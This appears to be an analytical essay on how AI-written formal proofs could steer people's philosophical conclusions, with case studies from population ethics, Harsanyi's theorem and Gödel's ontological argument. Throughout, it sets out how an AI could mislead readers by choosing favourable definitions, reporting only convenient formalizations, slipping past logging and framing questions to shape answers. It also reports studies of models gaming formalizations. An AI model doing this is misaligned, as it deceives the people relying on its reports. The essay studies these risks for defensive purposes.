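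The two definitions that rank A higher give conflicting answers in other cases. If one person with a welfare of 3 joins population A, the average drops from 10 to about 9.4, but the critical-level sum rises from 80 to 81. So an AI steering the answer towards A could choose whichever definition also supports its target answer to the next question.

The AI can control the answer even more finely by choosing the critical level. Z has the higher sum when $1000(1-c) > 10(10-c)$, or when $c$ is below $10/11$ (about 0.91). Z is ahead by 100 to 91 at a critical level of 0.9, but A is ahead by 90 to 0 at a critical level of 1. Readers who have accepted the general idea of a critical level may not realize that a change of 0.1 reverses the recommendation.

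The welfare numbers need an interpretation too. The zero point of a welfare scale can be moved, like that of a temperature scale. If it is moved so that everybody's score drops by 1, the totals become 90 for A and 0 for Z, so A now has the higher total. Anyone who compares totals therefore has to say what zero means, including people who read Harsanyi's theorem as a case for adding up welfare. An AI that chooses the scale has another chance to choose the answer.

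All of these definitions are legitimate, but each has unwelcome consequences. Adding up welfare leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any large population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Averaging implies that adding a happy person makes things worse if that person is less happy than everyone else. With a critical level of 2, adding one person with welfare −5 lowers the sum by 7, while adding ten people with welfare 1 lowers it by 10, so it is better to add one miserable person than ten whose lives are worth living.

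*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) explains that no scoring function can avoid every result of this kind. Together, the principles people would like it to satisfy imply a cycle in which each population has to be better than the next, and the last better than the first. Even an honest AI would therefore have to choose a definition that some people dislike, but a dishonest one can report the attractive theorem and leave out the repugnant one.

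Agreement about the principles might not be enough, because the logic in which the AI writes them can matter as well. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to study a smaller puzzle of Parfit's. It starts with a very happy population, A. A second population, A+, consists of the same people plus some others whose lives are good but less so. A third, B, is as large as A+, and everyone in it has a welfare slightly above the average of A+ but below that of A. Three judgments seem plausible:

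- A+ is at least as good as A, because adding good lives can't make things worse.
- B is better than A+, because it is more equal and has a higher average.
- A is better than B, because accepting the reverse and repeating the step leads to the repugnant conclusion.

Parent and Benzmüller used Isabelle to confirm that these judgments are inconsistent under their main definition of "best" if betterness is transitive, meaning that when one thing is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. Some philosophers have responded by giving up transitivity, but Parent and Benzmüller found that weakening it is enough. The inconsistency disappears if only "strictly better than" has to be transitive, a property called quasi-transitivity.

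This result is surprising because a short argument seems to rule it out. A is strictly better than B and B is strictly better than A+, so by quasi-transitivity A is strictly better than A+, which contradicts the first judgment. Parent and Benzmüller avoid the contradiction because they treat A, A+ and B as propositions that can be true in many possible worlds, and require quasi-transitivity only of the ranking of worlds. The ranking of propositions they derive from it may not be quasi-transitive.

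The outcome also depends on the meaning of "best". The judgments are consistent with quasi-transitivity if the best worlds are those at least as good as every alternative, but if the best worlds are those that no alternative beats, they are consistent with it only when there are infinitely many worlds. Few people who care about population ethics have an opinion on which definition to use. Parent and Benzmüller published the results for every combination they tried and left it to philosophers to say whether the encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more or less persuasive. An AI that preferred one answer could have published only a combination that supported it.

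### Proving many theorems and reporting the convenient ones

Suppose people ask an AI whether determinism rules out blame. It writes twenty formalizations, each with a definition of ability that some philosopher would defend, and finds that two of them make blame compatible with determinism. It reports only one of those two. The definitions are defensible, the proof is valid and the summary is accurate, but the people who asked don't know about the other nineteen formalizations.

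A simple formula shows how much an AI could gain from this. Say that it writes $n$ acceptable formalizations, and that each supports the conclusion it wants with independent chance $p$. The chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $n = 20$, the chance that at least one formalization supports the AI's preferred conclusion is 88%. With five formalizations it is 41%, and with twenty-nine it passes 95%. Suppose each formalization also has a 10% chance of supporting the opposite conclusion and otherwise leaves the question open. The chance that the twenty include proofs of both conclusions is then about 77%, so two AIs with opposite aims could usually each find a valid proof among the same twenty formalizations.

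These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the formalizations are independent. Formalizations of the same question share definitions, axioms and frameworks, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the twenty fall into four families whose members always agree, the chance of finding at least one favourable proof drops from 88% to 34%. If they all share a framework that settles the question, the chance stays at 10% however many the AI writes. But the AI can also choose formalizations deliberately, by trying small variations on a definition that comes close to the result it wants, as with the critical level. The formula's estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody has measured $p$ for any philosophical question.

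The closest experiments are in data analysis, where researchers also face many defensible choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) studied AI agents with opposing personas, one inclined towards a positive conclusion and one towards a negative one. Thousands of possible analyses passed a review for major errors, and some supported each side. Besides picking the results they liked at the end, the agents spent more of their effort on choices that favoured their side. The rank correlation between how strongly the positive persona preferred a choice and how positive that choice's results were was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Because the researchers assigned the personas, the study shows what a biased agent can do within the rules, but doesn't show that agents acquire such biases by themselves.

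An analyst's bias is also hard to infer from the result. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) describes a project in which twenty-nine teams of researchers analysed the same data and reached different conclusions, although they had little to gain from any particular answer. Their disagreement couldn't show which teams were right. According to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), human analysts' prior beliefs in studies of this kind were not strongly linked to their results. In the same paper, AI analysts worked under different personas. An auditor that screened out non-compliant analyses narrowed the spread between the personas but didn't remove it. Philosophers with no agenda would also produce different formalizations, so an AI's slanted choice could pass for ordinary disagreement.

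An AI required to report every formalization it tried could still leave some out. In the example about blame, a full report would show readers that two formalizations out of twenty supported the conclusion. People could make omissions harder by logging every statement the AI submits to the proof assistant. But a capable model can work out that 1,000 is more than 100 without a proof assistant, so it could discard the inconvenient definitions in its own reasoning and submit only one.

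### How closely this resembles specification gaming

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) compares unfaithful translations into Lean to specification gaming. It cites an experiment in which reasoning models told to defeat a chess engine exploited gaps in the evaluation. The purpose was to win at chess, but the objective was whatever the evaluation counted as a win.

People who ask an AI to settle a philosophical question with a proof want a true answer to the question they asked. In practice, the AI's objective is to produce something that passes the checker and looks to the reader like a faithful version of the question. As in the chess experiment, a system can meet its objective without giving people what they wanted, and the record of success is much the same either way. A more capable system is likely to find more ways to do this.

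Kim and colleagues measured how often models do this in logic problems. They define formalization gaming as errors in the translation that let a proof succeed when it would fail under a faithful translation. A model can meet this definition without intending to. Applying the definition requires a faithful translation for comparison, and the population example has no agreed one. All three definitions of "better" have defenders, and each leads to a proof. So an AI could steer readers towards Z without gaming the formalization in this sense.

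The largest difference between the two problems is that philosophy has no agreed measure of success. Anyone can replay a chess game and check whether the winner followed the rules. But if an AI defines "better" as "higher total", experts can study the definition for years and still disagree about whether anything went wrong, which makes failures hard to count.

People who verify software have part of the same problem. In *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis*, von Hippel, Dougherty and two others point out that nobody can define "secure" mathematically without first assuming what users want a program to do. *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly objects to proposals for proving AI systems safe, because such a proof moves the difficulty into the safety specification and the model of the world. Software developers can at least run the program and see whether its users complain.

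Another difference is that a human reader is part of the test. Unlike a chess evaluation, a reader might become more lenient when a model explains itself well. An AI could give its definitions reassuring names, put the doubtful one in a supporting file, or cite a famous philosopher who used it. Over time, readers might also get used to a definition that appears in every proof they see.

Judging whether a statement is faithful is hard even when no one is trying to deceive. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tested AI translations of competition mathematics problems into Lean. Each problem had exactly one right answer, so if Lean accepted proofs of two different answers, the translation had to be wrong. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, rejected most of these faulty translations, but both approved 17 of them. When the researchers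 told the judges that Lean had accepted two answers and asked why, both changed their verdict on all 17. Philosophical questions rarely have a single agreed answer, so a reader would seldom get such a clear warning.

Intent also matters, because gaming alone doesn't favour any particular answer. In a study by Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had to show that a win took place at a certain event, given a premise about the win's location. It wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", and then chose that reading. This is evidence that a model can notice a convenient misreading and still use it, but not that it was aiming for a particular conclusion.

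An AI that did care about the answer might pass over an easy proof and work hard on a difficult one, so a search for suspiciously trivial theorems could fail to catch it. Its errors would also all favour the same side, whereas honest mistakes may partly cancel out. One commenter on Dougherty and von Hippel's post guards against this by writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. The commenter still expects to make mistakes, but hopes they will be random.

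### Premises in plain view

Defenders of formalization have a good reply to much of this. A philosopher who argues in ordinary prose can shift the meaning of "selfish" from one paragraph to the next, perhaps without noticing. In a Lean file, the definition appears once and applies everywhere. If an AI has distorted the question, anyone can find the distortion in the file and object to it.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a disputed doctrine. Austrian economists in the tradition of Ludwig von Mises try to derive economic laws from general premises about human action, and other economists have long doubted that this is possible. The paper comes with a Lean file that states its core axioms in one place. Readers can paste the file into a website, where it compiles in about thirty seconds, and compare its axioms with those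 in the text. The file also constructs models in which the axioms hold, which shows that they are consistent. None of this shows that the axioms are true of real people, but critics can now see exactly which assumptions to dispute.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also argue for making hidden assumptions explicit. Some eugenicist arguments, for example, work only if human races are a real biological division. A formal version has to include that assumption, and opponents can then challenge it directly.

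How much this helps depends on what the AI did. Readers who go through the whole file can find a strange definition of "selfish" or an axiom about duties, and the definition of a free contract should make them wonder whether any contract meets it. But the checker's list of axioms won't show them a loaded definition. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of AI agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by using a shortcut in a definition.

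Explicit premises help much less when the distortion lies in what the AI left out. The theorem about killing and letting die has no objectionable premise, so to spot the problem a reader has to think of a distinction that the formal language lacks. Selective reporting is even harder to detect. A reader who sees "better" defined as "higher total" can ask about the average only if she already knows it is an option, and in a less familiar debate she may not know the alternatives.

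## The case against resting philosophy on formalization

Some philosophers would distrust a proof about blame even if an honest AI had written it. They think that replacing an everyday word with a precisely defined one often leaves the original question unanswered. If they are right, people could make sure that an AI had no hidden motives and still get correct proofs that don't address what puzzled them.

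### Strawson's objection and Carnap's reply

In 1963, P. F. Strawson objected that explication, Carnap's method of replacing vague concepts with exact ones, can answer a different question from the one asked. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. The man wants to understand love, which even an accurate physiology textbook would not explain.

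Pinder (2018) thinks people often reduce the objection to this joke, and sets out a more careful version in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*. For Strawson, a typical philosophical problem is an argument that seems sound but has an unacceptable conclusion. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so it seems to be neither. If a physicist replaces "warm" with "temperature", defined by thermometer readings, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can show which of them is mistaken about the temperature. But the physicist hasn't said whether the plate is warm, or explained why the original argument was convincing. Strawson thought that solving the problem required finding the mistake and explaining why people make it.

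The proof about determinism and blame is open to the same objection. Someone may believe that a liar deserves blame and also feel that his upbringing left him no choice. A Lean proof can establish that the liar lacked a formally defined ability, but it won't explain why that person has both intuitions unless somebody connects the defined ability to the one they had in mind.

Strawson accepted that a formal concept could help if it stayed very close to the ordinary one. But he thought most of the help would come from explaining how the two concepts relate, and that this explanation requires a good understanding of the ordinary concept. In a Lean file, the explanation would appear in the comments or the English summary, which the kernel doesn't check.

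Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but crude. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap also believed that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that if one disappears when stated precisely, it was never a real problem.

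Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, finds this reply inadequate, because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, while Strawson's philosopher does want to understand the ordinary concept. But Maher thinks explication can help her anyway. His example is the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that finding something that is both F and G makes it more probable that all F are G. On this view, seeing a black crow should make it more probable that all crows are black. Anyone who tries to define "more probable" exactly soon notices that whether the claim is true depends on what else people know, which Nicod didn't specify. Suppose an island has a million birds, including either 10 crows, all black, or 1,000 crows, one of them white. A bird picked at random is about a hundred times as likely to be a black crow in the second case, so picking one makes it less probable that all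 the crows are black.

Maher restricted Nicod's claim to cases with no background evidence, defined a formal substitute for "more probable", and proved that the claim is false for the substitute. He gave two reasons to think the claim is also false in the ordinary sense: the substitute agrees with the ordinary concept in other cases, and the proof still makes sense when he translates it back into ordinary words. Readers could ask an AI for the same kind of translation. The theorem that every free contract is fair would become "every free contract is fair because there are no free contracts", and readers could see that it gives them no reason to sign one.

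Pinder points out that Maher's argument uses the ordinary concept alongside the formal one, so it doesn't answer Strawson's complaint about replacing the ordinary concept altogether. This distinction matters for AI-written proofs. People can learn a lot from a formal definition of blame while they keep asking about blame in the ordinary sense, but if they replace the ordinary concept with the definition, they will have changed the subject, even if the AI never meant them to.

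### Falling for a definition

Formal definitions easily replace intuitions, partly because they look like serious research. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021), who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), warns that formal models seem "so much more serious" than the fuzzy intuitions behind them. The paper describes two traps for researchers with a mathematical background.

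One mistake is to define an idea hastily and then study the definition instead of the idea. This feels like progress because theorems about the definition hold even if the definition fits the idea badly. The author made this mistake with goal-directedness, roughly how far a system acts as if it has goals, and a colleague had to point it out. Testing a definition against several very different uses of the concept makes the mistake easier to catch.

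The other trap is to judge the definition by mathematical standards such as elegance and generality. A definition may be elegant because it leaves out a detail that matters. In the population example, "higher total" is arguably the most elegant of the three definitions, since it needs no division and no critical level. An AI trying to steer people toward population Z could truthfully recommend "higher total" as the simplest definition. Philosophers give simplicity some weight, but it is a weak reason to think that a thousand lives barely worth living are better than ten good ones.

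These warnings come from one researcher's experience. They also apply less to philosophers and social scientists, whom the researcher encourages to build more mathematical models because these fields already distrust such models. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied that formal work can clear up a confused idea, citing Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect. adamShimi answered that later work from MIRI had questioned some of Pearl's assumptions. Still, people can often test the predictions of Pearl's methods by experiment, whereas a definition of blame makes no such predictions.

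### Philosophy as the extension of human concepts

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, explains why such checks are hard to find. He sees much of philosophy as extending human concepts to unfamiliar cases. People start with judgments about familiar cases, propose a principle that fits them, test it on stranger cases, and revise both the principle and the judgments when they conflict.

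One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He doubts there is a single correct way to extend people's existing moral practices to this case. But people may still care a great deal about how this is done, because only some ways of extending their concepts are their own. This is why he writes about "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy.

Carnap's method of replacing vague concepts with exact ones leads to a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no replacement is the correct one, and people can only ask which is more useful for some purpose. They have to ask this in a different language from the one the replacement belongs to. So a proof that uses a particular definition of "better" can't show that people should have chosen that definition.

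If there is no correct answer about the pigs, it is harder to say what an AI does wrong when it steers people, because it can't get the answer wrong as it could with a sum. But it can extend people's concepts in ways they would reject after careful thought. Different people might also reach different conclusions after such thought, as Carlsmith acknowledges, so somebody has to decide whose judgment the AI should follow.

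He uses the term "conceptual research" for work that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily evaluate. It includes philosophy, long-range forecasting, and arguments that a new AI system will be safe. Forecasters can at least practise on short-range predictions and see how they did. Philosophers never get that kind of feedback, especially in ethics. They may come to agree, but that doesn't show they are right.

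Wei Dai fears that AI systems will lag behind in philosophy. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to be good at it eventually, although perhaps not as soon as people need. He worries more about disposition, meaning whether an AI that knows how people would extend a concept will extend it that way. A proof assistant can't test this. An AI that understood exactly what people mean by "blame" could still choose a different definition, and its understanding would help it find one they wouldn't question.

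Carlsmith sees a difficulty with having the AI ask people, as a safeguard, whether its definition matches what they mean. A very capable AI might be able to predict how a person's answer will change with the way it presents the question. Suppose it asks a woman whether "higher total" captures what she means by "better". She will probably say yes if it illustrates the definition with a happy child born into a happy family, and probably no if it uses population Z instead. Both illustrations are accurate, and she may not know that the AI could have chosen the other one.

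Even an AI that doesn't want to manipulate a person has to present a philosophical question to her somehow, and if it can predict how she will answer each version, its choice of version decides what she says. To behave well, it would need to understand well how manipulating people differs from informing them, which philosophers haven't worked out. All of this is a prediction about future systems. Carlsmith adds that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. He is most concerned about mistakes that people can't later correct, such as bad early decisions about how to govern the settlement of space.

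### The case for formalizing anyway

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Executable philosophy*, takes almost the opposite view. He wants philosophical ideas to be precise enough to use in a computer program. A twenty-page paper that analyses good chess moves in terms of which moves are "better" doesn't help anyone write a program that plays chess. When programmers try to write an idea as code, they often discover that the idea was confused, or that the code doesn't do what they had vaguely imagined.

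Yudkowsky would ask which process in the brain produces the feeling of free will, rather than whether free will is compatible with determinism, because the first question has an answer whether or not people mean anything coherent by "free will". Strawson could say that this openly changes the subject. But Yudkowsky also requires an explanation of why the original question confused people, and Strawson asked for much the same explanation. They may disagree more about how to find a solution than about what counts as one.

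Yudkowsky also warns against a mistake he calls greedy reductionism. A programmer who can measure control of the centre of a chessboard might treat this as the whole of good chess. The program would then lose games, which would expose the mistake, but there are no games to expose a bad definition of "better". Yudkowsky advises people to check whether they have "merely chopped off all the interesting parts of the problem", a check that no compiler can do for them.

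An AI can also steer people in ordinary prose, by letting a word like "selfish" change meaning partway through an argument. If people stopped asking for formal proofs because they distrusted the definitions, they might instead get essays that leave their definitions unstated.

Carnap himself mixed up two meanings of "confirmed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that evidence $E$ can confirm a hypothesis $H$ by making it likely, or only by making it more likely than it was before. Suppose a test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 0.1% to 5%. The result confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but not the first, because she is still probably healthy. The two meanings look different as formulas:

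$$P(H\mid E) > t \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(H\mid E) > P(H),$$

where $t$ is a threshold such as 90%. Carnap failed to separate them properly in parts of the first edition of his book on probability, but he corrected the mistake in the preface to the second. His book was full of formulas, so formal writing didn't prevent the confusion, though it probably made the mistake easier to find and describe.

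A suspicious reader who had to choose between an AI's essay and its Lean file would do better with the file, but a trusting reader might not, because she may believe a theorem more readily than an essay. Whether people are easier to steer with proofs or with prose matters more to the dispute than whether formalization is ever misleading, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### A test for faithful translation

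A reader with the Lean file in front of her still needs some way to judge whether it is faithful. Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, argue that people should judge a formula by the inferences it supports. Reinmuth (2020), in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, sets out their test in full. It has two principles, and the definition of selfishness fails the first:

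- **Reliability:** a formula is an adequate translation of a sentence only if every argument it makes valid is intuitively correct in ordinary language.
- **Ambitiousness:** a translation is better the more intuitively correct arguments it makes valid.

A traditional example is "Every horse is an animal, so every head of a horse is a head of an animal." Everyone accepts this argument. A crude translation of the conclusion uses $F$ for "is a head of a horse" and $G$ for "is a head of an animal":

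$$\forall x\,(Fx \to Gx).$$

This says that everything that is $F$ is also $G$. It doesn't mention horses or animals separately, so it doesn't follow from the premise, and the translation does badly on ambitiousness. A better translation uses $H$ for "is a horse", $J$ for "is an animal" and $Ixy$ for "$x$ is a head of $y$":

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\exists y\,(Hy \wedge Ixy) \to \exists y\,(Jy \wedge Ixy)\bigr).$$

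In words, anything that is a head of some horse is a head of some animal. This does follow from the premise, because the horse is also an animal.

The test can also reveal that a formal language leaves something out. In the language that describes acts only by their outcomes, "He let her drown, so he drowned her" is valid, although most people would reject it. An opponent who thinks of that argument can use it to show the language is inadequate.

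The test helps less when people disagree about which arguments are correct. Both sides of the debate about determinism accept "She was tied up, so she couldn't have helped him", and a definition of ability that made this argument invalid would be bad. But they disagree about "The laws and the past made it certain that she would lie, so she couldn't have done otherwise." This argument is valid if the ability to do otherwise requires a possible world with the same laws and past in which she doesn't lie, but invalid under the conditional definition. Each side's definition passes the test by that side's own standards. The test of faithfulness can therefore rule out bad definitions, but it can't settle which definition is right when each matches different people's considered judgments.

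Surveys can replace a philosopher's own intuitions with evidence about how people use a word. Pinder describes an experiment in which Jonah Schupbach showed people balls drawn from one of two urns and asked how well each urn would explain the draws. He compared their answers with several formulas for how well a hypothesis $h$ explains evidence $e$. The best match on average was

$$\frac{P(h\mid e)-P(h\mid \neg e)}{P(h\mid e)+P(h\mid \neg e)}.$$

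People can measure how closely a formal concept resembles an ordinary one, at least in simple cases where the probabilities are known. But if half the people in a survey about blame held one view and half held another, a definition that matched the average answer might match nobody's concept.

Nobody can test a translation against every argument in which the sentence might appear, so Peregrin and Svoboda settle for a sample and expect better results from a larger and more varied one. Reinmuth notes that testing one translation also requires holding the translations of other sentences fixed. This is reasonable if those translations are well established, but if an AI has written the whole file, there may be no trusted translations to start from.

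A formula can even pass the test when it means something different from the original sentence. "Every horse that has a head is an animal that has a head" is about horses, not their heads, but its formula also follows from the premise that every horse is an animal. The argument "Every head of a horse is a head of an animal, and Fury is a horse with a head, so Fury is an animal" might expose the difference, because it is valid under the wrong formula and invalid under the right one. But everyone knows that horses are animals, so the argument sounds correct and gives people no reason to reject the wrong formula. Brun (2014), in *Reconstructing Arguments*, proposes a further rule, which Reinmuth examines. Two translations of a sentence can both be adequate only if they are equivalent, if one is a more detailed version of the other, or if some adequate third translation is a more detailed version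 of both. The rule implies that the two formulas about horses can't both be adequate, but it doesn't determine which one is wrong.

Peregrin and Svoboda (2023), in *Establishing Logical Forms*, treat logical forms as formulas that people assign to sentences, and deny that a sentence must have some true logical form that would settle such cases. Baumgartner and Lampert (2008), in *Adequate formalization*, go further and argue that we can't use logic to judge whether informal arguments are valid, only to make their structure clear. If so, a Lean proof can show readers how one version of an argument about blame works, but it can't show that the original informal argument is valid.

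Peregrin and Svoboda conclude that finding a good translation means looking for a reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgments and their principles to each other until they fit. *Reflective equilibrium* (2025) describes this method as popular but controversial and notes that few philosophers have developed it in detail. When a definition conflicts with someone's judgment about an argument, she may reasonably revise either one, so an untrusted AI could argue for revising the judgment whenever that suited its aims. Philosophers designed these tests for colleagues who make honest mistakes, and there seems to be no published trial of them against an AI that chooses its definitions strategically. A cautious reader could choose her own sample of arguments and write down which ones she finds correct before the AI shows her any definition. She could still change her mind later,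 but she would know that she had and could ask what persuaded her.

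## How long people have taken to notice misleading formalizations

There are no trials with a deceptive AI, but philosophers and economists have argued about formal results for decades. Their publications show how long competent readers took to object when a formal statement didn't match the question it was meant to capture. As far as anyone knows, the people who produced these results were honest, and they wrote down their definitions and axioms for others to check.

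### Harsanyi's sum of utilities

Utilitarians think one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. Others agree that wellbeing matters but give extra weight to people who have little of it. The early utilitarians offered hardly any argument for adding up wellbeing without such weights. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, the economist Harsanyi (1955) used a theorem to argue for doing so.

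Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises. They concern a fixed group of people and the gambles that might decide what happens to them:

- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for her obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is a version of the Pareto principle.

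The axioms of expected utility theory are rules for consistent choice under risk. Anyone who follows them ranks gambles as if she had given every outcome a number, called its utility, and compared the average utility of each gamble. The numbers come from her preferences between gambles. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a week in Rome for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of a month there and a 40% chance of no holiday. If we give the month a utility of 10 and no holiday a utility of 0, the week must have a utility of 6.

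From the three premises it follows that the overall ranking matches a weighted sum of people's utilities,

$$a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_nu_n,$$

where every weight $a_i$ is positive. Harsanyi concluded that he had justified utilitarianism. In 1981 the economist Paul Samuelson still called his results "the resurrection for ethics of additive hedonism".

By then Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, had objected that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such". The utilities in the sum represent how people rank gambles, and nothing in the premises makes them a measure of wellbeing. For example, suppose that we can measure wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100 and that each person's utility is the square root of her wellbeing. She is then cautious about risk. A certain wellbeing of 36 is as good for her as a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0, although the gamble gives her an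 average wellbeing of 60. Two people could share wellbeing in either of these ways:

| Wellbeing of the two people | Sum of wellbeing | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A utilitarian prefers the unequal outcome because it contains more wellbeing. The sum of utilities favours the equal one.

Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two people gets a wellbeing of 100 and which gets 0. Each has an expected utility of 5, the same as if they were sure to get 25, so by the Pareto principle the coin toss is exactly as good as 25 each. If it also makes no difference which of them gets the 100, the coin toss is exactly as good as giving it to one of them. So the premises imply that an outcome with a total wellbeing of 100 is no better than one with a total of 50, and that 36 each is better than both. We would expect this ranking from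 somebody who gives extra weight to the badly off, but Harsanyi's theorem was supposed to support the opposite view.

The weights cause another problem. If the first person's utility counts double, the unequal outcome scores 20 and the equal one 18, so the ranking flips back. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that a version of the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the size of the utility numbers already has an independent meaning.

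Sen pressed his objection in the mid-1970s, about twenty years after Harsanyi's paper. Peter Diamond had already attacked the second premise in 1967, because it implies that tossing a coin between two equally good outcomes is no better than just choosing one, even when the toss would be fairer. So critics questioned an axiom years before the interpretation of the conclusion became a prominent dispute. That is understandable, since the axioms were stated explicitly and the step from utility to wellbeing wasn't one of them.

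Harsanyi replied to Sen's critique in 1977 that people who choose policies by adding up utilities but refuse to call those utilities welfare are engaged in a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi had clearly failed to grasp Sen's point. According to *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept the critique without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. The critique became better known only after the economist John Weymark surveyed the debate in 1991.

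### Whether there was anything to notice

The philosopher John Broome doubts that people have "a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative". They can say which of two lives is better, but perhaps not how much better. If he is right, the figures 100 and 36 in the example mean nothing until somebody chooses a scale, and one way to choose it is by using gambles.

Broome and Mathias Risse also argued that expected utility theory contains not only a ranking but also an operation that mixes two gambles into a third. Broome thought this operation gave meaning to the sizes of utility differences. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored this feature, but argues that it doesn't rescue Harsanyi's conclusion. So the critics had also overlooked part of the formal theory, which came to light only after another round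 of criticism.

Greaves goes further and defends Harsanyi. She compares wellbeing to the size of cubes. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the edge, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. In her view, "wellbeing" was just as unsettled before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to pick a meaning, and under the one he picked, the theorem does support a weighted form of utilitarianism. She faults him only for not saying that he was choosing a meaning. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she admits that Sen and Weymark's view appears to be dominant.

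Greaves also asks what the rival scale would be. One proposal counts the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, so that a change of ten steps is twice as large as a change of five. This assumes that happiness is all that matters and that the number of steps is finite, and Greaves sees no reason to think that each step is equally important. But her defence works only for readers who had no definite scale of this kind in mind. A reader who did have one would be wrong to conclude from the theorem that they should add up wellbeing on that scale.

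Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap with more mathematics. They introduce a separate symbol for wellbeing and imagine a utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total wellbeing. They assume she can extend this ranking to gambles without breaking any of Harsanyi's premises. Under some technical conditions, wellbeing and utility must then agree, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The square-root example violates this assumption, because the utilitarian would have to give up one of the premises. She counts the coin toss as equal to 50 each, since its total is always 100, but the Pareto principle makes it only as good as 25 each.

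Greaves replies that calling a new symbol "utility" doesn't tell anyone what it measures. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) contains a similar result, in which utilities from gambles coincide with utilities from a different theory, but it suggests almost the opposite lesson. If the two notions shouldn't coincide, the result may show that one of Harsanyi's axioms is too strong. Experts accept Harsanyi's theorem, but nearly seventy years later they still disagree about what it means.

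### Gödel's ontological argument

The logician Kurt Gödel left a 1970 manuscript with a formal argument that God exists. It treats some properties as "positive", without defining the word, and calls a being God-like if it has every positive property. Dana Scott, another logician, produced a slightly different version with these axioms:

- For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
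- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- Being God-like is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

The conclusion of Gödel's ontological argument is that a God-like being necessarily exists. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo confirmed that this conclusion follows, using automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by themselves. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reports that one of these programs, Leo-II, also found that Gödel's own axioms contradict each other. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) dates that finding to a study presented in 2016, 46 years after Gödel's manuscript.

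Where Scott assumes that being God-like is positive, Gödel has an axiom about combining positive properties. But the contradiction comes from another difference, a single clause in the definition of essence. Gödel defined a property $\varphi$ as an essence of a being $x$ if $\varphi$ necessarily implies every property that $x$ has:

$$\forall\psi\,\bigl(\psi(x)\to\Box\forall y\,(\varphi(y)\to\psi(y))\bigr).$$

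The box means "necessarily". Scott added the clause requiring $x$ to have the property $\varphi$. Without it, a property that nothing can have, such as being different from itself, is an essence of everything, because it vacuously implies every other property. A being has necessary existence only if each of its essences necessarily belongs to something, so nothing could have necessary existence. Necessary existence would then imply every property and its negation. Since necessary existence is positive, all of these would be positive too, but the axioms don't allow both a property and its negation to be positive.

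Anyone trained in logic can follow this in a few minutes, yet it apparently went unnoticed for decades. The 46-year gap probably makes it seem harder to find than it was, because Scott's version included the missing clause and people who studied that version had no contradiction to find. The result is now undisputed. Benzmüller has proved the contradiction again in Lean, with no special assumptions about necessity except that at least one possible world exists. He and Scott also found two repairs. One restores the clause, and the other stops a property that nothing can have from implying every other property.

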